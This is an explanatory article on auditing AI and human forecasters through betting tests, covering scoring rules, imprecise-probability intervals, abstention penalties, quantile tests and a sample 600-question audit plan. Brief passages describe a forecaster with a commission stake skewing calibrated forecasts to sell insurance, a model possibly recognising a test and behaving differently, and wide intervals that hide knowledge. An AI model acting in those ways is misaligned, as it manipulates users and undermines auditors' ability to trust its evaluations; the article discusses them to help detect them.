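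The forecasting site Metaculus pits a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best AI systems. In Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. On yes-or-no questions, 100 Metaculus points correspond to a difference of 1 in the log score, which is also the growth rate of a Kelly bettor's capital. The scores therefore imply how long someone using the professionals' forecasts would need to multiply a budget by 20 at the AI team's prices:

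| Season and AI team | AI team's score per question | Questions for a twentyfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 15 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 240 |
| Summer 2026, ten best systems | −0.26 | 1,150 |
| Summer 2026, all 274 systems | −12.08 | 25 |

These figures are correct only if the measured gaps are the true ones. The two small gaps could easily be zero, in which case no number of questions would be enough. *FutureEval* still shows a very large change in one year for the best systems, and a large difference between them and the field as a whole.

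### Winning by gambling on one event

Rankings exaggerate the skill of whoever comes first, and the problem is worse when one event decides many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hidden fair coin. Other coins are tossed later, each with a 2/3 chance of heads if the hidden coin landed heads and a 1/3 chance if it landed tails. Nobody sees the hidden coin, so the honest forecast for each later toss is 1/2. The table gives expected log scores per toss, where closer to zero is better.

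| Forecast for every toss | If the hidden coin is heads | If it is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but rarely wins. With 100 tosses, one of the two gamblers wins about 96% of the time.

Multiplying the gains from questions that settle on the same day in a betting test is the same mistake. If the hidden coin landed heads, a tester who bets at the honest price of 1/2 with a forecast of 2/3 will typically appear to have multiplied the budget by nearly 300 after 100 tosses. A dollar spread over all the tosses would gain about 33 cents, or lose about as much if the hidden coin landed tails.

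The answers to many forecasting questions can depend on a single election. In September 2024, a forecaster who wanted to top a ranking on American politics in 2025 could have picked a winner of the presidential election and answered every other question as if that result were certain. Paleka and colleagues quote the human winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. They found no clear evidence that language models do the same, but a developer who tries many systems and keeps the top scorer could accidentally select one that made this kind of bet. To avoid this, they suggest testing each system over several separate periods, each with a different starting date, so that no single election or pandemic affects every period.

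### Who could profit from a leading model

Professional forecasters can no longer be relied on to beat the best AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few top superforecasters had lost confidence that they could. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest in August 2026, though de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. An ordinary bettor with no special information should expect to lose when betting against the best AI systems.

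A bettor who follows market prices has a better chance of profiting, at least against a model that doesn't use them. In the simulation by Gu and colleagues, a bettor who knew only the market price would have made money from every AI tested, though perhaps only by luck from the best ones. This advantage disappears if the AI gives market prices the right weight. A bettor can also profit from newer information, such as an election result the model doesn't have, or by noticing a detail in a question's rules that the model doesn't account for.

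The systems discussed so far were built for forecasting. Cassi's, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the answers of several models. Someone who asks a chat assistant for a probability usually gets one answer from one model, perhaps without a search. Many more people could probably profit by betting against those answers, including anyone with access to one of the better AI forecasters.

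## Intervals, quantiles and abstention

Chat assistants often answer questions about the future with a range, such as "between 20% and 40%", or decline to give a number. To test such answers by betting, a tester first has to decide which bets each answer makes available to bettors.

### A buying price and a selling price

De Finetti assumed that anyone who won't buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley built a full theory without it in 1991.

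In Walley's theory, a forecaster quotes two prices for a contract that pays 1 dollar if an event happens. The lower price is the most it will pay for the contract, and the upper price is the least it will accept for selling one. Between the two prices, it refuses to trade. A range of 20% to 40% for rain therefore lets a bettor sell the forecaster a contract for 20 cents or buy one for 40. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives two reasons for leaving a gap. The forecaster's information may be scarce or conflicting, or the forecaster may be unable to work out its probability more precisely.

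Walley's theory has two standards of consistency:

- Prices avoid sure loss if they allow no Dutch book. As Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, explain, this is the case exactly when at least one probability distribution fits inside all the intervals.
- Prices are coherent if, in addition, no quoted price could be tightened using only the bets that the forecaster already accepts. Each end of each interval then belongs to some distribution that fits all of them.

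Suppose a forecaster gives an event a range of 0.2 to 0.4 and its negation a range of 0.5 to 0.7. Probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 fit both ranges, so there is no Dutch book, but the prices are not coherent. The forecaster will sell a contract on the negation for 70 cents, gaining 70 cents if the event happens and losing 30 if it doesn't. Buying a contract on the event for 30 cents would have the same result, yet the forecaster will pay only 20. Similarly, selling the event for 40 cents is equivalent to buying the negation for 60, but the forecaster will pay only 50. Raising these buying prices to 30 and 60 cents would commit the forecaster only to bets it already accepts in another form.

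| Range for the event | Range for its negation | Probabilities of the event that fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 | no sure loss, but not coherent |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 | coherent |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 | only 0.3 | no sure loss, but not coherent |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.7 | none | Dutch book |

In the last row, a bettor buys the event for 25 cents and the negation for 70, and collects a dollar for 95 cents.

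Wide intervals can also allow a Dutch book. In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and the forecaster gives each a range of 0.05 to 0.30. A bettor can buy all three contracts for 90 cents, and together they are certain to pay $1. Ranges of 0.25 to 0.50, which are just as wide, are coherent.

Avoiding sure loss is a weak standard on its own. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out that a forecaster can meet it while offering less for one contract than for another that never pays more. For example, the forecaster could offer 20 cents for a contract on control of at least 70% of a territory and 30 cents for one on at least 75%.

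A gap between the two prices can also hide inconsistent answers. A model that gives 0.66 for one wording of a question and 0.74 for another allows a Dutch book, which it would avoid by quoting 0.66 to 0.74 for both. The arbitrage profit equals the smallest margin on both sides of every price that removes all guaranteed profit, so it shows how large a gap a model would need.

### The forecaster who always says 0 to 1

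A forecaster who quotes the interval from 0 to 1 on every event can never lose. Bettors must pay $1 for a contract that pays at most $1, and they get nothing for selling one, so they can't profit even if they know the outcome. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, describes this as the safe strategy against an expert who knows the outcome. A forecaster who must quote a single price does best against such an expert by announcing 0 or 1, whichever seems more likely to be right, but may still lose.

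Defensive forecasting requires a record of past outcomes and knowledge of the bettor's strategy, but a forecaster can quote an interval of 0 to 1 without either. Such quotes are also coherent. Dragonevskiy treats a wide interval as honest ignorance, provided that some probability distribution fits all the quotes. This is fair to an honest forecaster, but a forecaster that knows the answer and withholds it offers the same bets.

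### Scores, coverage and fees

One remedy is to score the intervals. Seidenfeld and colleagues tried a version of the Brier score that uses whichever end of the interval is closer to the outcome. A range of 0.2 to 0.4 then gets a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, while a range of 0 to 1 never gets a penalty. They also prove that no single-number score can make the honest interval the uniquely best report.

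Their own remedy is to compare a set of intervals only with rivals that are at least as precise. Under this rule, ranges of 0.25 to 0.50 for each of the three outcomes beat ranges of 0.05 to 0.30, with a total penalty of 0.375 instead of 0.495 whichever outcome occurs. The comparison identifies misplaced intervals, but it doesn't stop a forecaster from giving a range of 0 to 1 and getting a perfect score, which no rival can beat.

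Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) trace the difficulty to forecasters who can't rank the reports they could give (*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*). If a forecaster believes only that a probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7, one report may have the better expected score at 0.5 and another at 0.7. They show that a score that never discourages honesty must then be constant, so the interval from 0 to 1 scores as well as a precise forecast.

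Under one proposal, the person using the forecast first announces several rules for turning a range into a decision, such as averaging it or assuming the worst, and the chance of drawing each. If the forecaster knew exactly which rule would apply, it could report only what that rule needs, such as 0.6 in place of 0.5 to 0.7. If a coin toss decides whether the lower or the upper end counts, the forecaster has a reason to state both honestly. This works only if the forecaster judges its own prospects by the same rules, because one that privately settles on 0.6 will report 0.6 for both ends.

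A second remedy is to require coverage, meaning that the true value must lie inside the range often enough. When the range is for a probability, a range of 0 to 1 would always meet this requirement. Nobody can check coverage case by case, either. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) explains that each patient or flight is different and yields only one outcome, which isn't enough to reveal its probability.

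Coverage is easier to check when the range is for a quantity, such as next month's sales, but a forecaster can still reach 80% coverage by giving an unlimited range four times out of five and an absurd one the fifth time. Penalizing width prevents this. Suppose the penalty for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the penalty for width, but removes 10 from the penalty for missing whenever the outcome lies well above that end. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher outcome exceeds 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves a 10% chance that the outcome falls above it and a 10% chance that it falls below.

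The third remedy is a penalty for refusing. An honest forecaster who states a probability p expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p). If the penalty for refusing is 0.16, the forecaster should expect a better score from answering whenever p is below 0.20 or above 0.80. A penalty of 0.25 removes any reason to refuse, and with no penalty, refusing is never worse than answering. For answers that are simply right or wrong, a tester can give 1 point for a right answer, take away 4 for a wrong one and give 0 for declining. Answering then raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. The tester has to choose the penalty based on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

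Dragonevskiy suggests training a language model with both scores that reward narrow intervals and bettors who punish unfounded ones. The hope is that these opposing pressures would bring the intervals to a width that matches the model's real uncertainty, but this is still only a conjecture.

### Bets as insurance

Zhao and Ermon have the forecaster's customers do the betting. In their example, Alice is considering a medical product that is worth 10 dollars to her if it works and costs her 2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working for her, so she expects to gain 4 dollars, but the forecast may be wrong in her case. She therefore makes a bet in which she pays the forecaster 6 dollars if the product works and receives 6 if it doesn't, so that she gains 4 dollars either way.

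The forecaster may also state a margin c around its probability μ. It then buys at μ − c and sells at μ + c, as in Walley's theory. A customer who chooses a stake b receives b(y − μ) − |b|c, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A customer who wants full insurance sets b to the loss if the event happens minus the loss if it doesn't. For Alice this is −10 − 2 = −12. With a margin of 0.05 she pays an extra 60 cents and ends up with 3.40 dollars in either case. This equals her expected gain without insurance if the true probability were 0.45, the worst value for her in the stated range.

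This guarantee holds whatever the true probability is. If the product has only a 10% chance of working for Alice, the forecaster loses 4.80 dollars on average. A customer who already knows the product won't work can take the forecaster's 6 dollars without intending to use it.

Zhao and Ermon protect the forecaster with an algorithm that widens the margin after losses and narrows it after gains. If stakes are bounded, the forecaster's average loss per bet tends to zero, even when customers try to exploit the forecaster. However, going from 10,000 bets to a million reduces the proven bound on that average loss only by a factor of about three.

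The algorithm also keeps the margin small by driving the forecaster's average gain towards zero. A forecaster who always quoted 0 to 1 would profit from every customer who bought insurance, and the algorithm would respond by narrowing the range. But this only works if customers buy at bad prices. If nobody bets against a very wide range, the forecaster's account stays at zero and the range need not narrow.

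In a simulation with 2015 flight records from one American airline, the forecaster predicted delays of more than 20 minutes and passengers could insure against them. For example, if the predicted probability plus the margin was 0.20, a passenger could agree to pay 25 dollars if the flight was on time and receive 100 dollars if it was delayed. Insurance raised both the airline's revenue and the total benefit to airline and passengers, because cautious passengers became more willing to fly. The passengers and their preferences were simulated, so the results don't show how real customers would behave.

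The scheme compensates people for wrong probabilities but doesn't correct the probabilities, so Alice may still use a product that does nothing for her. In further simulations, Zhao and Ermon found that even a calibrated forecaster nearly always misstated the expected loss of individual customers. For a language model, the guarantee would also require a company to pay out.

### Betting on quantiles

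A quantile forecast gives the quantity that corresponds to a fixed probability. If a shop's 0.7 quantile for tomorrow's sales is 120 units, sales should be 120 or less with probability 0.7. The forecaster is in effect offering to buy or sell, at 70 cents, a contract that pays $1 if sales are 120 or less. It can't avoid betting by giving a probability interval of 0 to 1, because the tester has already set the price.

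*Bet on Features* turns this into a betting test. Before each outcome, the bettor chooses a number λ. For a quantile of level α, the bettor's capital is multiplied by 1 + λ(1 − α) if the outcome is at or below the stated quantile, and by 1 − λα otherwise. With α = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, the factors are 1.15 and 0.65, and the expected factor is 1 if the forecast is right. The tester rejects the forecasts once the capital reaches 20. For sales in whole units, even a correct quantile can cover slightly more than 70% of outcomes, so the article also gives a version of the test that allows for this.

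The overall share of outcomes that fall below a forecast quantile can be misleading. Suppose sales stay at or below the 0.7 quantile on 90% of ordinary days but on only 50% of days with a promotion, and each type makes up half of all days. The overall share is 70%, so a bettor who ignores promotions has nothing to exploit. A bettor who knows which days have promotions and bets according to the true frequencies typically multiplies their capital by 20 in about 29 days. The bettors in *Bet on Features* have to learn such patterns as they bet, by adjusting a weight for each feature, such as the price or the day of the week.

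The first experiments tested the method on artificial data. When the forecasts were correct, the bettors rejected them in about 5% of 1,000 series, each 1,460 days long, as intended. In another experiment, the overall share of outcomes below the quantile was right, but each outcome depended on the one before. A bettor who remembered the last outcome usually detected this fault quickly, while one who didn't remember it rarely detected the fault before the end of the series.

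The main test used Chronos-2, a general time-series forecasting model, on sales at 1,115 Rossmann stores. For quantiles near the middle, the bettor who used no features seldom rejected the forecasts. Bettors who knew whether there was a promotion, or whether it was Saturday, rejected them far more often. Using every feature didn't always help, because a bettor who uses only the most informative one can learn faster.

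An 80% range is a pair of quantiles, usually at 0.1 and 0.9, and a tester should bet on each end separately. If outcomes fall above the range 20% of the time and never below it, the coverage is exactly 80%, but both quantiles are wrong.

### Which bets a language model's answer offers

The same reading applies to the ways in which a language model expresses uncertainty:

| The model's answer | Bets open to a bettor | When they settle |
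|---|---|---|
| "I am 80% sure of this answer" | buy or sell at 80 cents a contract on the answer being right | when someone checks the answer |
| "I am at least 80% sure" | sell that contract to the model for 80 cents | when someone checks the answer |
| "The chance is 60% to 80%" | sell at 60 cents or buy at 80 | when the event happens or the deadline passes |
| "Between 100 and 150, with 80% confidence" | buy or sell at 80 cents a contract on the range | when the figure is known |
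| "Between 100 and 150" | none, because there is no price | – |
| "I don't know" | none | – |

For a factual question, a tester can settle the first kind of bet immediately by looking up the answer. The bet is on the particular answer given, so a model that answers differently on each try offers a different bet each time. This is why near-certain answers to the same question could contradict one another in the tests by Matta and colleagues.

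A range of probabilities is much harder to refute than a single number. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to events that happen 55% of the time. A bettor who knows this needs about 60 questions for a twentyfold gain. If the model gives a range of 60% to 80% instead, the bettor can sell a $1 contract on each event for only 60 cents, and needs about 580 questions. If the events happen 65% of the time, the bettor can't profit. The outcome of a single event can't show that its probability was outside the range.

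A bettor who tests only a model's answers learns nothing about the questions it declined. If a model states 95% confidence in its answers and 95% of them are right, it passes whether it answered 90 questions out of 100 or only the 20 easiest.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, deal with refusals by reversing the burden of proof. They study specialist language models that an organisation such as a hospital runs itself, with an automatic check that passes or fails each answer. The system tries each question five times, takes the majority answer and uses the share of tries that agree as its confidence. It releases the answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold. For each of 15 possible thresholds, a bettor bets against the starting hypothesis that the answers above it fail too often.

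If the limit is 5% failures, an answer that passes multiplies the bettor's capital by 1 + 0.05λ, one that fails multiplies it by 1 − 0.95λ, and one below the threshold leaves it unchanged. The system may use a threshold only after the capital for it has grown large enough. If a model is never confident enough to answer, the capital stays at 1 and the system may never use the threshold, whereas the model would pass an ordinary betting test. With a 5% error rate shared among the 15 thresholds and the largest stakes the method allows, the capital becomes large enough only after at least 239 answers above a threshold without a single failure.

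Khosravi and Huo also require the system to use the most permissive approved threshold, which prevents needless refusals. They tested ten methods on eight sets of specialist questions and on models that kept learning during use. Theirs was the only method that met the error guarantee and avoided blanket refusal in every setting. The guarantee covers only failures that the automatic check detects, and allows the failure rate to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the system releases more answers. It also assumes that more confident answers fail no more often than less confident ones.

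No automatic check can supply hundreds of results in advance for forecasts about next year, so a tester can instead ask the model the declined questions again in a separate session and insist on a number. Declining was justified if the forced answers turn out much worse than the voluntary ones, but it withheld useful forecasts if they are equally good. Insisting may change the answers, since small changes in a prompt can move a model's prices.

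## What the absence of profit proves about reliability

After running tests like these, an auditor would like to tell users something simple: many bettors tried to profit from this model's forecasts and failed, so you can rely on them. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. If the forecasts had been badly wrong, at least one of the bettors could have noticed.
2. Enough questions settled for that bettor to get rich.
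3. The tested questions resemble the ones users will ask.
4. Nobody influenced the outcomes, chose the questions to suit themselves or knew the answers in advance.
5. The model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.

It also needs a reason why people who never bet should care whether bettors profit.

### A bettor's gain and a user's loss

Suppose a model gives a 20% chance of rain. For Ann, the nuisance of carrying an umbrella costs $3 and getting soaked costs $10. If she trusts the forecast, she expects going without the umbrella to cost her $2, so she leaves it at home. If it really rains on 40% of such days, going without costs her $4 on average. That is $1 a day more than carrying the umbrella would have cost, and $2 a day more than she expected. A bettor who buys ten contracts at 20 cents each, each paying $1 if it rains, gains an average of $2 a day from the same error.

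The same link exists for any choice between two actions:

1. Let d(y) be how much better off the user would have been with the other action, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Then d(y) = d(0) + by, with b = d(1) − d(0).
2. The user trusted the forecast p, so the other action must have looked no better at that probability. Write d(0) + bp = −m, where m is zero or more.
3. Subtracting gives d(y) = b(y − p) − m.

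Here b(y − p) is the profit of a bettor with stake b, and m is the margin by which the user preferred her own choice. For Ann, b is 10 and m is 1, so her regret is the bettor's $2 profit minus $1. On average, then, a user's regret cannot exceed the matching bettor's profit. If no bettor who looks only at the price can profit, no user who acts only on the price could have done better by responding to it differently. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) state the exact version of this result, which is that forecasts are calibrated if and only if no user has this kind of regret, whatever the decision.

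A bettor's profit doesn't prove that a particular user was harmed. If it rained on 25% of the days, the bettor would gain 50 cents a day, but Ann would still be right to leave the umbrella at home. Ben, whose decision is closer because carrying an umbrella costs him only $2.20, would lose. He goes without because he expects to lose $2, but he loses $2.50 on average, 30 cents more than if he had carried it. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) proves that for any record of forecasts, some user's regret is exactly half the squared calibration error. For an error of 0.10 on every question, that is only 0.005 per question, so a bettor can make money from errors that cost many users very little.

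Regret measured from a finite record can be misleading. If every forecast is a different number, someone with hindsight can pick the best response to each one separately. Bairaktari and colleagues show that even perfect forecasts between 1/3 and 2/3 then appear to cause a regret of at least 1/9, however long the record is. They prove that no measure can protect every user who acts on the exact numbers and also be estimated from data. Their solution is for users to round the forecasts before acting on them, which most people probably do anyway.

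*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines a guarantee for a stated group of users, called decision calibration. It has two conditions: acting on the forecasts is at least as good for these users as using any other decision rule from the group, and their average loss matches what the forecasts implied. Ann's extra $2 violates the second condition. If a language model's confidence is calibrated only for its top answer, it protects users who just decide whether to accept that answer or decline for a fixed loss, but not a doctor who has to weigh the probabilities of several diseases to choose a treatment. All these guarantees are averages over many cases, and they don't cover users who also use facts of their own, such as Ann if she has seen black clouds.

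Average scores can't replace this analysis, because a forecaster with a better score can be less profitable to trust. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) describe a setting where half of all events happen and a forecaster that always forecasts 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of a rival that always forecasts the base rate of 0.50. Suppose a user can buy or sell one contract on each question at an outside price of 10 cents. If she trusts the rival, she always buys and gains an average of 40 cents per question. If she trusts the forecaster with the better score, she sells whenever it forecasts 0 and gains an average of only 30 cents.

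Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score has a blind spot like this. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a user's regret from following the forecasts instead of the base rate is at most four times the calibration error. An auditor can estimate the worst case by checking only users who buy or sell at a fixed outside price, for each price from 0 to 1, because the largest regret among them is at least half the largest regret of any user.

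### Whether any bettor could have noticed

Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A model that gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, and a bettor who sees only those prices cannot expect to profit. Someone who follows Vatican politics might pick five front-runners and split a dollar among them at 1 cent a contract. If one of the five wins, the bet pays $20. A model that gave each front-runner 10% and everyone else 0.5% would be far more useful, yet it would look worse calibrated, because the front-runners' success rate would be 20% rather than the forecast 10%.

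No list of bettors covers every possible error, and a forecaster that sees its results and knows the bettors' rules can pass the test without knowing anything about the subject. The best remedy is to include bettors who know whatever users know or could easily look up, such as the latest news, the market price and the long-run frequency for that type of question. The auditor can then use the record to support a narrower claim, such as "no bettor who knew the market price could profit", but not the claim that no bettor could profit.

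The auditor can also test the bettors by distorting a copy of the forecasts, for example by moving each one ten percentage points towards 0 or 1, and having the same bettors bet against the copy. If none of them gets rich, their failure to get rich against the real forecasts is no evidence that those forecasts are reliable.

### How many questions have to settle

It takes about 133 questions to expose a ten-point error at a price of 0.70, and it can take thousands to expose errors about rare events. The figures in the table are for a bettor who knows the true probability and bets accordingly.

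| Stated probability | True probability | Questions for a twentyfold gain | Expected events among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 67 | 13.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 765 | 15.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 7,700 | 15.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 77,500 | 15.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 213 | 2.1 |

A bettor needs about 15 events, where the forecasts implied about 8, to show that a model puts a small risk at half its true level. This number is about the same however rare the event is. If the events are dam failures, 15 is too many to wait for. Larger errors show up much sooner, and about two events are enough when a model understates a risk tenfold.

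Mistakes in recording outcomes are a separate problem for rare events. Paleka and colleagues report that automated settlement gets 1% to 5% of questions wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives each event a probability of 0.001, and 1% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly. The record will contain about eleven times as many events as it should. A bettor who adjusts to the record will make a twentyfold gain in about 180 questions, even though every forecast was right. An auditor should therefore check by hand every rare event recorded as having happened.

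A test that finds nothing may have been too short, as in Wilson's comparison of professionals with AI systems. A more convincing approach is to reverse the bet, as Khosravi and Huo did when deciding which answers a system may release. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that the model is bad and lets a bettor win money by betting against that hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis might be that events to which the model gives 0.70 happen at most 60% of the time. The bettor buys at a price of 0.60, treating the model's 0.70 as the true probability. If the model is right, the bettor makes a twentyfold gain in about 139 questions. Refuting the hypothesis that such events happen at least 80% of the time takes about 106. Positive evidence of reliability therefore takes about as many questions as evidence against it, but the auditor has to decide in advance how large an error would matter.

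### Whether the tested questions resemble the user's

Test sets contain questions that settle quickly and that somebody has already written down. Paleka and colleagues counted 6,402 questions on ForecastBench, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. The benchmark's other half comes from forecasting sites and markets. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that half of these questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so they were close to decided when the forecasters saw them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that every question is yes-or-no and that the settled ones tend to have short horizons. Subject also matters, since *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models recent news improved their forecasts in some fields and worsened them in others.

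Conditional questions are often the most useful for policy, but they are the hardest to settle because bets on them are cancelled when the condition fails. If each condition has a 5% chance, an auditor who needs 133 settled bets has to ask roughly 2,660 questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

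Even when a conditional bet settles, it may reflect a correlation rather than the effect of a policy. A party may win an election because the economy is already weak, so a good forecaster will expect a weak economy if that party wins, whatever its policies would do. Markets can't pay out on the effect of the policies, because we see only what follows the actual election result. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch both versions play out. It is uncertain whether skill at the game carries over to real economies.

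Bets on forecasts for 2036 can't be settled until 2036, long after the company will have retired the model. A bettor can profit sooner if the model's price for a distant event drifts predictably from month to month, but this test won't detect a price that is wrong and never moves. Success at short range is only indirect evidence of reliability at long range, since Andrews and Sarkar found that forecasts were less coherent at longer horizons.

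Even the best human forecasters' skill may not carry over from one subject to another. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress in AI. Superforecasters, who have the best record in geopolitics, underestimated that progress more than AI experts did. A betting record in geopolitics would not have revealed this weakness.

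A better test would draw its questions at random from those users actually ask, give bettors a separate budget for each kind of question, and judge the forecaster's reliability on each kind separately. For kinds of questions that rarely settle, nobody knows whether the forecasts are reliable.

### Influence, self-interest and leaks

Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that predictions can change what they predict. If a popular assistant gives a small bank a 90% chance of failing this month, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. No bettor profits from the forecast, although the bank might have survived if the forecast had been 5%. An auditor can keep test forecasts from influencing events by sealing them until the outcomes are known, but the problem returns when the assistant publishes its forecasts.

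A forecaster with a stake in users' decisions can also pass a calibration test while serving its own interests. Suppose rain follows a wet day 80% of the time and a dry day 20% of the time, and half of all days are wet. The forecaster earns a commission on rain insurance, which customers buy whenever the forecast is 60% or more. Honest forecasts would sell insurance on half of all days. The forecaster can instead say 60% after every wet day and half of the dry ones, and 20% after the rest. It rains on 60% of the days given a 60% forecast, so the forecasts are still calibrated, but they sell insurance on three-quarters of all days. Jain and Perchet (2026) prove in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* that a forecaster who has to stay calibrated can distort honest forecasts only by merging them into their average.

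A bettor who remembers yesterday's weather defeats the scheme. When the forecast is 60% after a dry day, this bettor sells rain contracts worth 20 cents for 60 cents, and needs about nine such days to multiply their money by twenty. An auditor testing an assistant whose owner profits from certain decisions should therefore include bettors who know the public facts behind each forecast.

Leaks are more common than manipulation. Testing on real future events takes months, so researchers often ask models about past events as if from an earlier date. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking, from the standpoint of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Given a grading date of 2025, a model could rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set gave away their answers in a similar way, and at least 10%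 in another. Search tools also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 brings up American politics, because what happened in 2021 affects the search engine's results.

No bettor can profit from the forecasts of a model that had access to the answers, but the same model may fail on questions whose answers are not yet available. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking only about events that are still open and recording each forecast before the outcome.

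### The model in the test and the model in use

Models are usually tested with more careful prompts than users write. ForecastBench has run its own baseline models on identical questions with and without the current market price in the prompt. It reports results on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. A forecaster who gave 68% to everything that happened and 32% to everything that didn't would score 68. In Dominus's analysis, the models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9. An audit that supplied the prices would therefore have measured mainly the market's knowledge, and a user who asked the same models without a price would have got forecasts barely better than answering 50% every time.

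Companies also replace models, and the models' sources of information change. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) cautions that past competence doesn't guarantee future reliability, and that test sets may not match the conditions of a particular use. A model might also recognise a test, since a question with a formal deadline and three sentences of settlement rules looks very different from a worried homeowner's message.

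The best way to fix these problems is to test forecasts from real use. The auditor takes a random sample of forecasts that the model has already given to users, with the users' own wording and whatever tools were switched on, and the bettors bet on those. The model can't adjust its behaviour for the sample, because the auditor picks it after the forecasts are made. The bettors keep betting after the audit, with a fresh budget for each new version of the model. This needs the company's cooperation and the users' consent, and many private questions have no outcome that an outsider can verify.

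### An audit of 600 questions

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether users can act on the probabilities that a chat assistant gives for events in the coming month. The plan has six parts, all fixed before the first outcome arrives:

1. **Questions.** The auditor samples 600 yes-or-no forecasts from real conversations, spread over many subjects so that no single event decides a large share of them. The calculations below assume that the outcomes are independent given what was known at the time.
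2. **Bettors.** There are 20 betting rules. They assume that the forecasts are too extreme, too timid, too high or too low, each by one of five amounts. Each rule runs on five groups of questions: all of them, politics, economics, those where a public market price is above the model's, and those where it is below. This makes 100 strategies.
3. **Budget.** Each strategy starts with 1 cent of a $1 budget. The alarm sounds if the total ever reaches $20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the forecasts are right.
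4. **Linked questions.** For 100 topics, the auditor asks about an event, its negation, a second wording and a later deadline, each in a separate chat, and calculates the arbitrage profit. No outcomes are needed, so these topics can include events in the 2030s and conditional questions.
5. **Baseline.** A simple program answers every question with the long-run frequency for its type.
6. **Score.** The auditor compares the Brier scores of the model and the baseline, and lets the model bet against the baseline's prices.

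Suppose the model's forecast is 0.70 on half of the questions and 0.30 on the other half, and the baseline's forecast is always 0.50.

In the first example, the model is overconfident. Events happen 60% of the time when it forecasts 0.70 and 40% of the time when it forecasts 0.30. The strategy that fits this error halves each forecast's distance from 0.50. To trigger the alarm, it has to turn its 1 cent into $20 on its own, which takes about 337 questions at an average log growth of 0.0226 per question. The actual number depends on luck, but the strategy has about a 90% chance of triggering the alarm within 600 questions.

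If the overconfidence were confined to politics, and a fifth of the questions were political, the strategy would need 337 political questions, or nearly 1,700 in all, so the audit would probably miss the problem. It would also probably miss an error half as large. If the events happened 65% and 35% of the time, the best strategy would need about 1,300 questions and would succeed within 600 only about 8% of the time.

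The other checks add information that the bettors don't provide:

| Model | Frequency of events at 0.70 and at 0.30 | Alarm within 600 questions | Brier score | Model's bets against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 70% and 30% | unlikely | 0.21 | twentyfold gain in about 36 questions |
| Overconfident | 60% and 40% | likely | 0.25 | slow loss |
| Baseline, always 0.50 | – | none from bettors who see only prices | 0.25 | – |

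The overconfident model's forecasts contain useful information that its Brier score alone doesn't reveal, because the score is exactly the same as the baseline's. The winning betting strategy that triggers the alarm also shows how to correct the forecasts. Relabelling them as 0.60 and 0.40 lowers the Brier score to 0.24, and a bettor using the relabelled forecasts would make a twentyfold gain against the baseline in about 149 questions.

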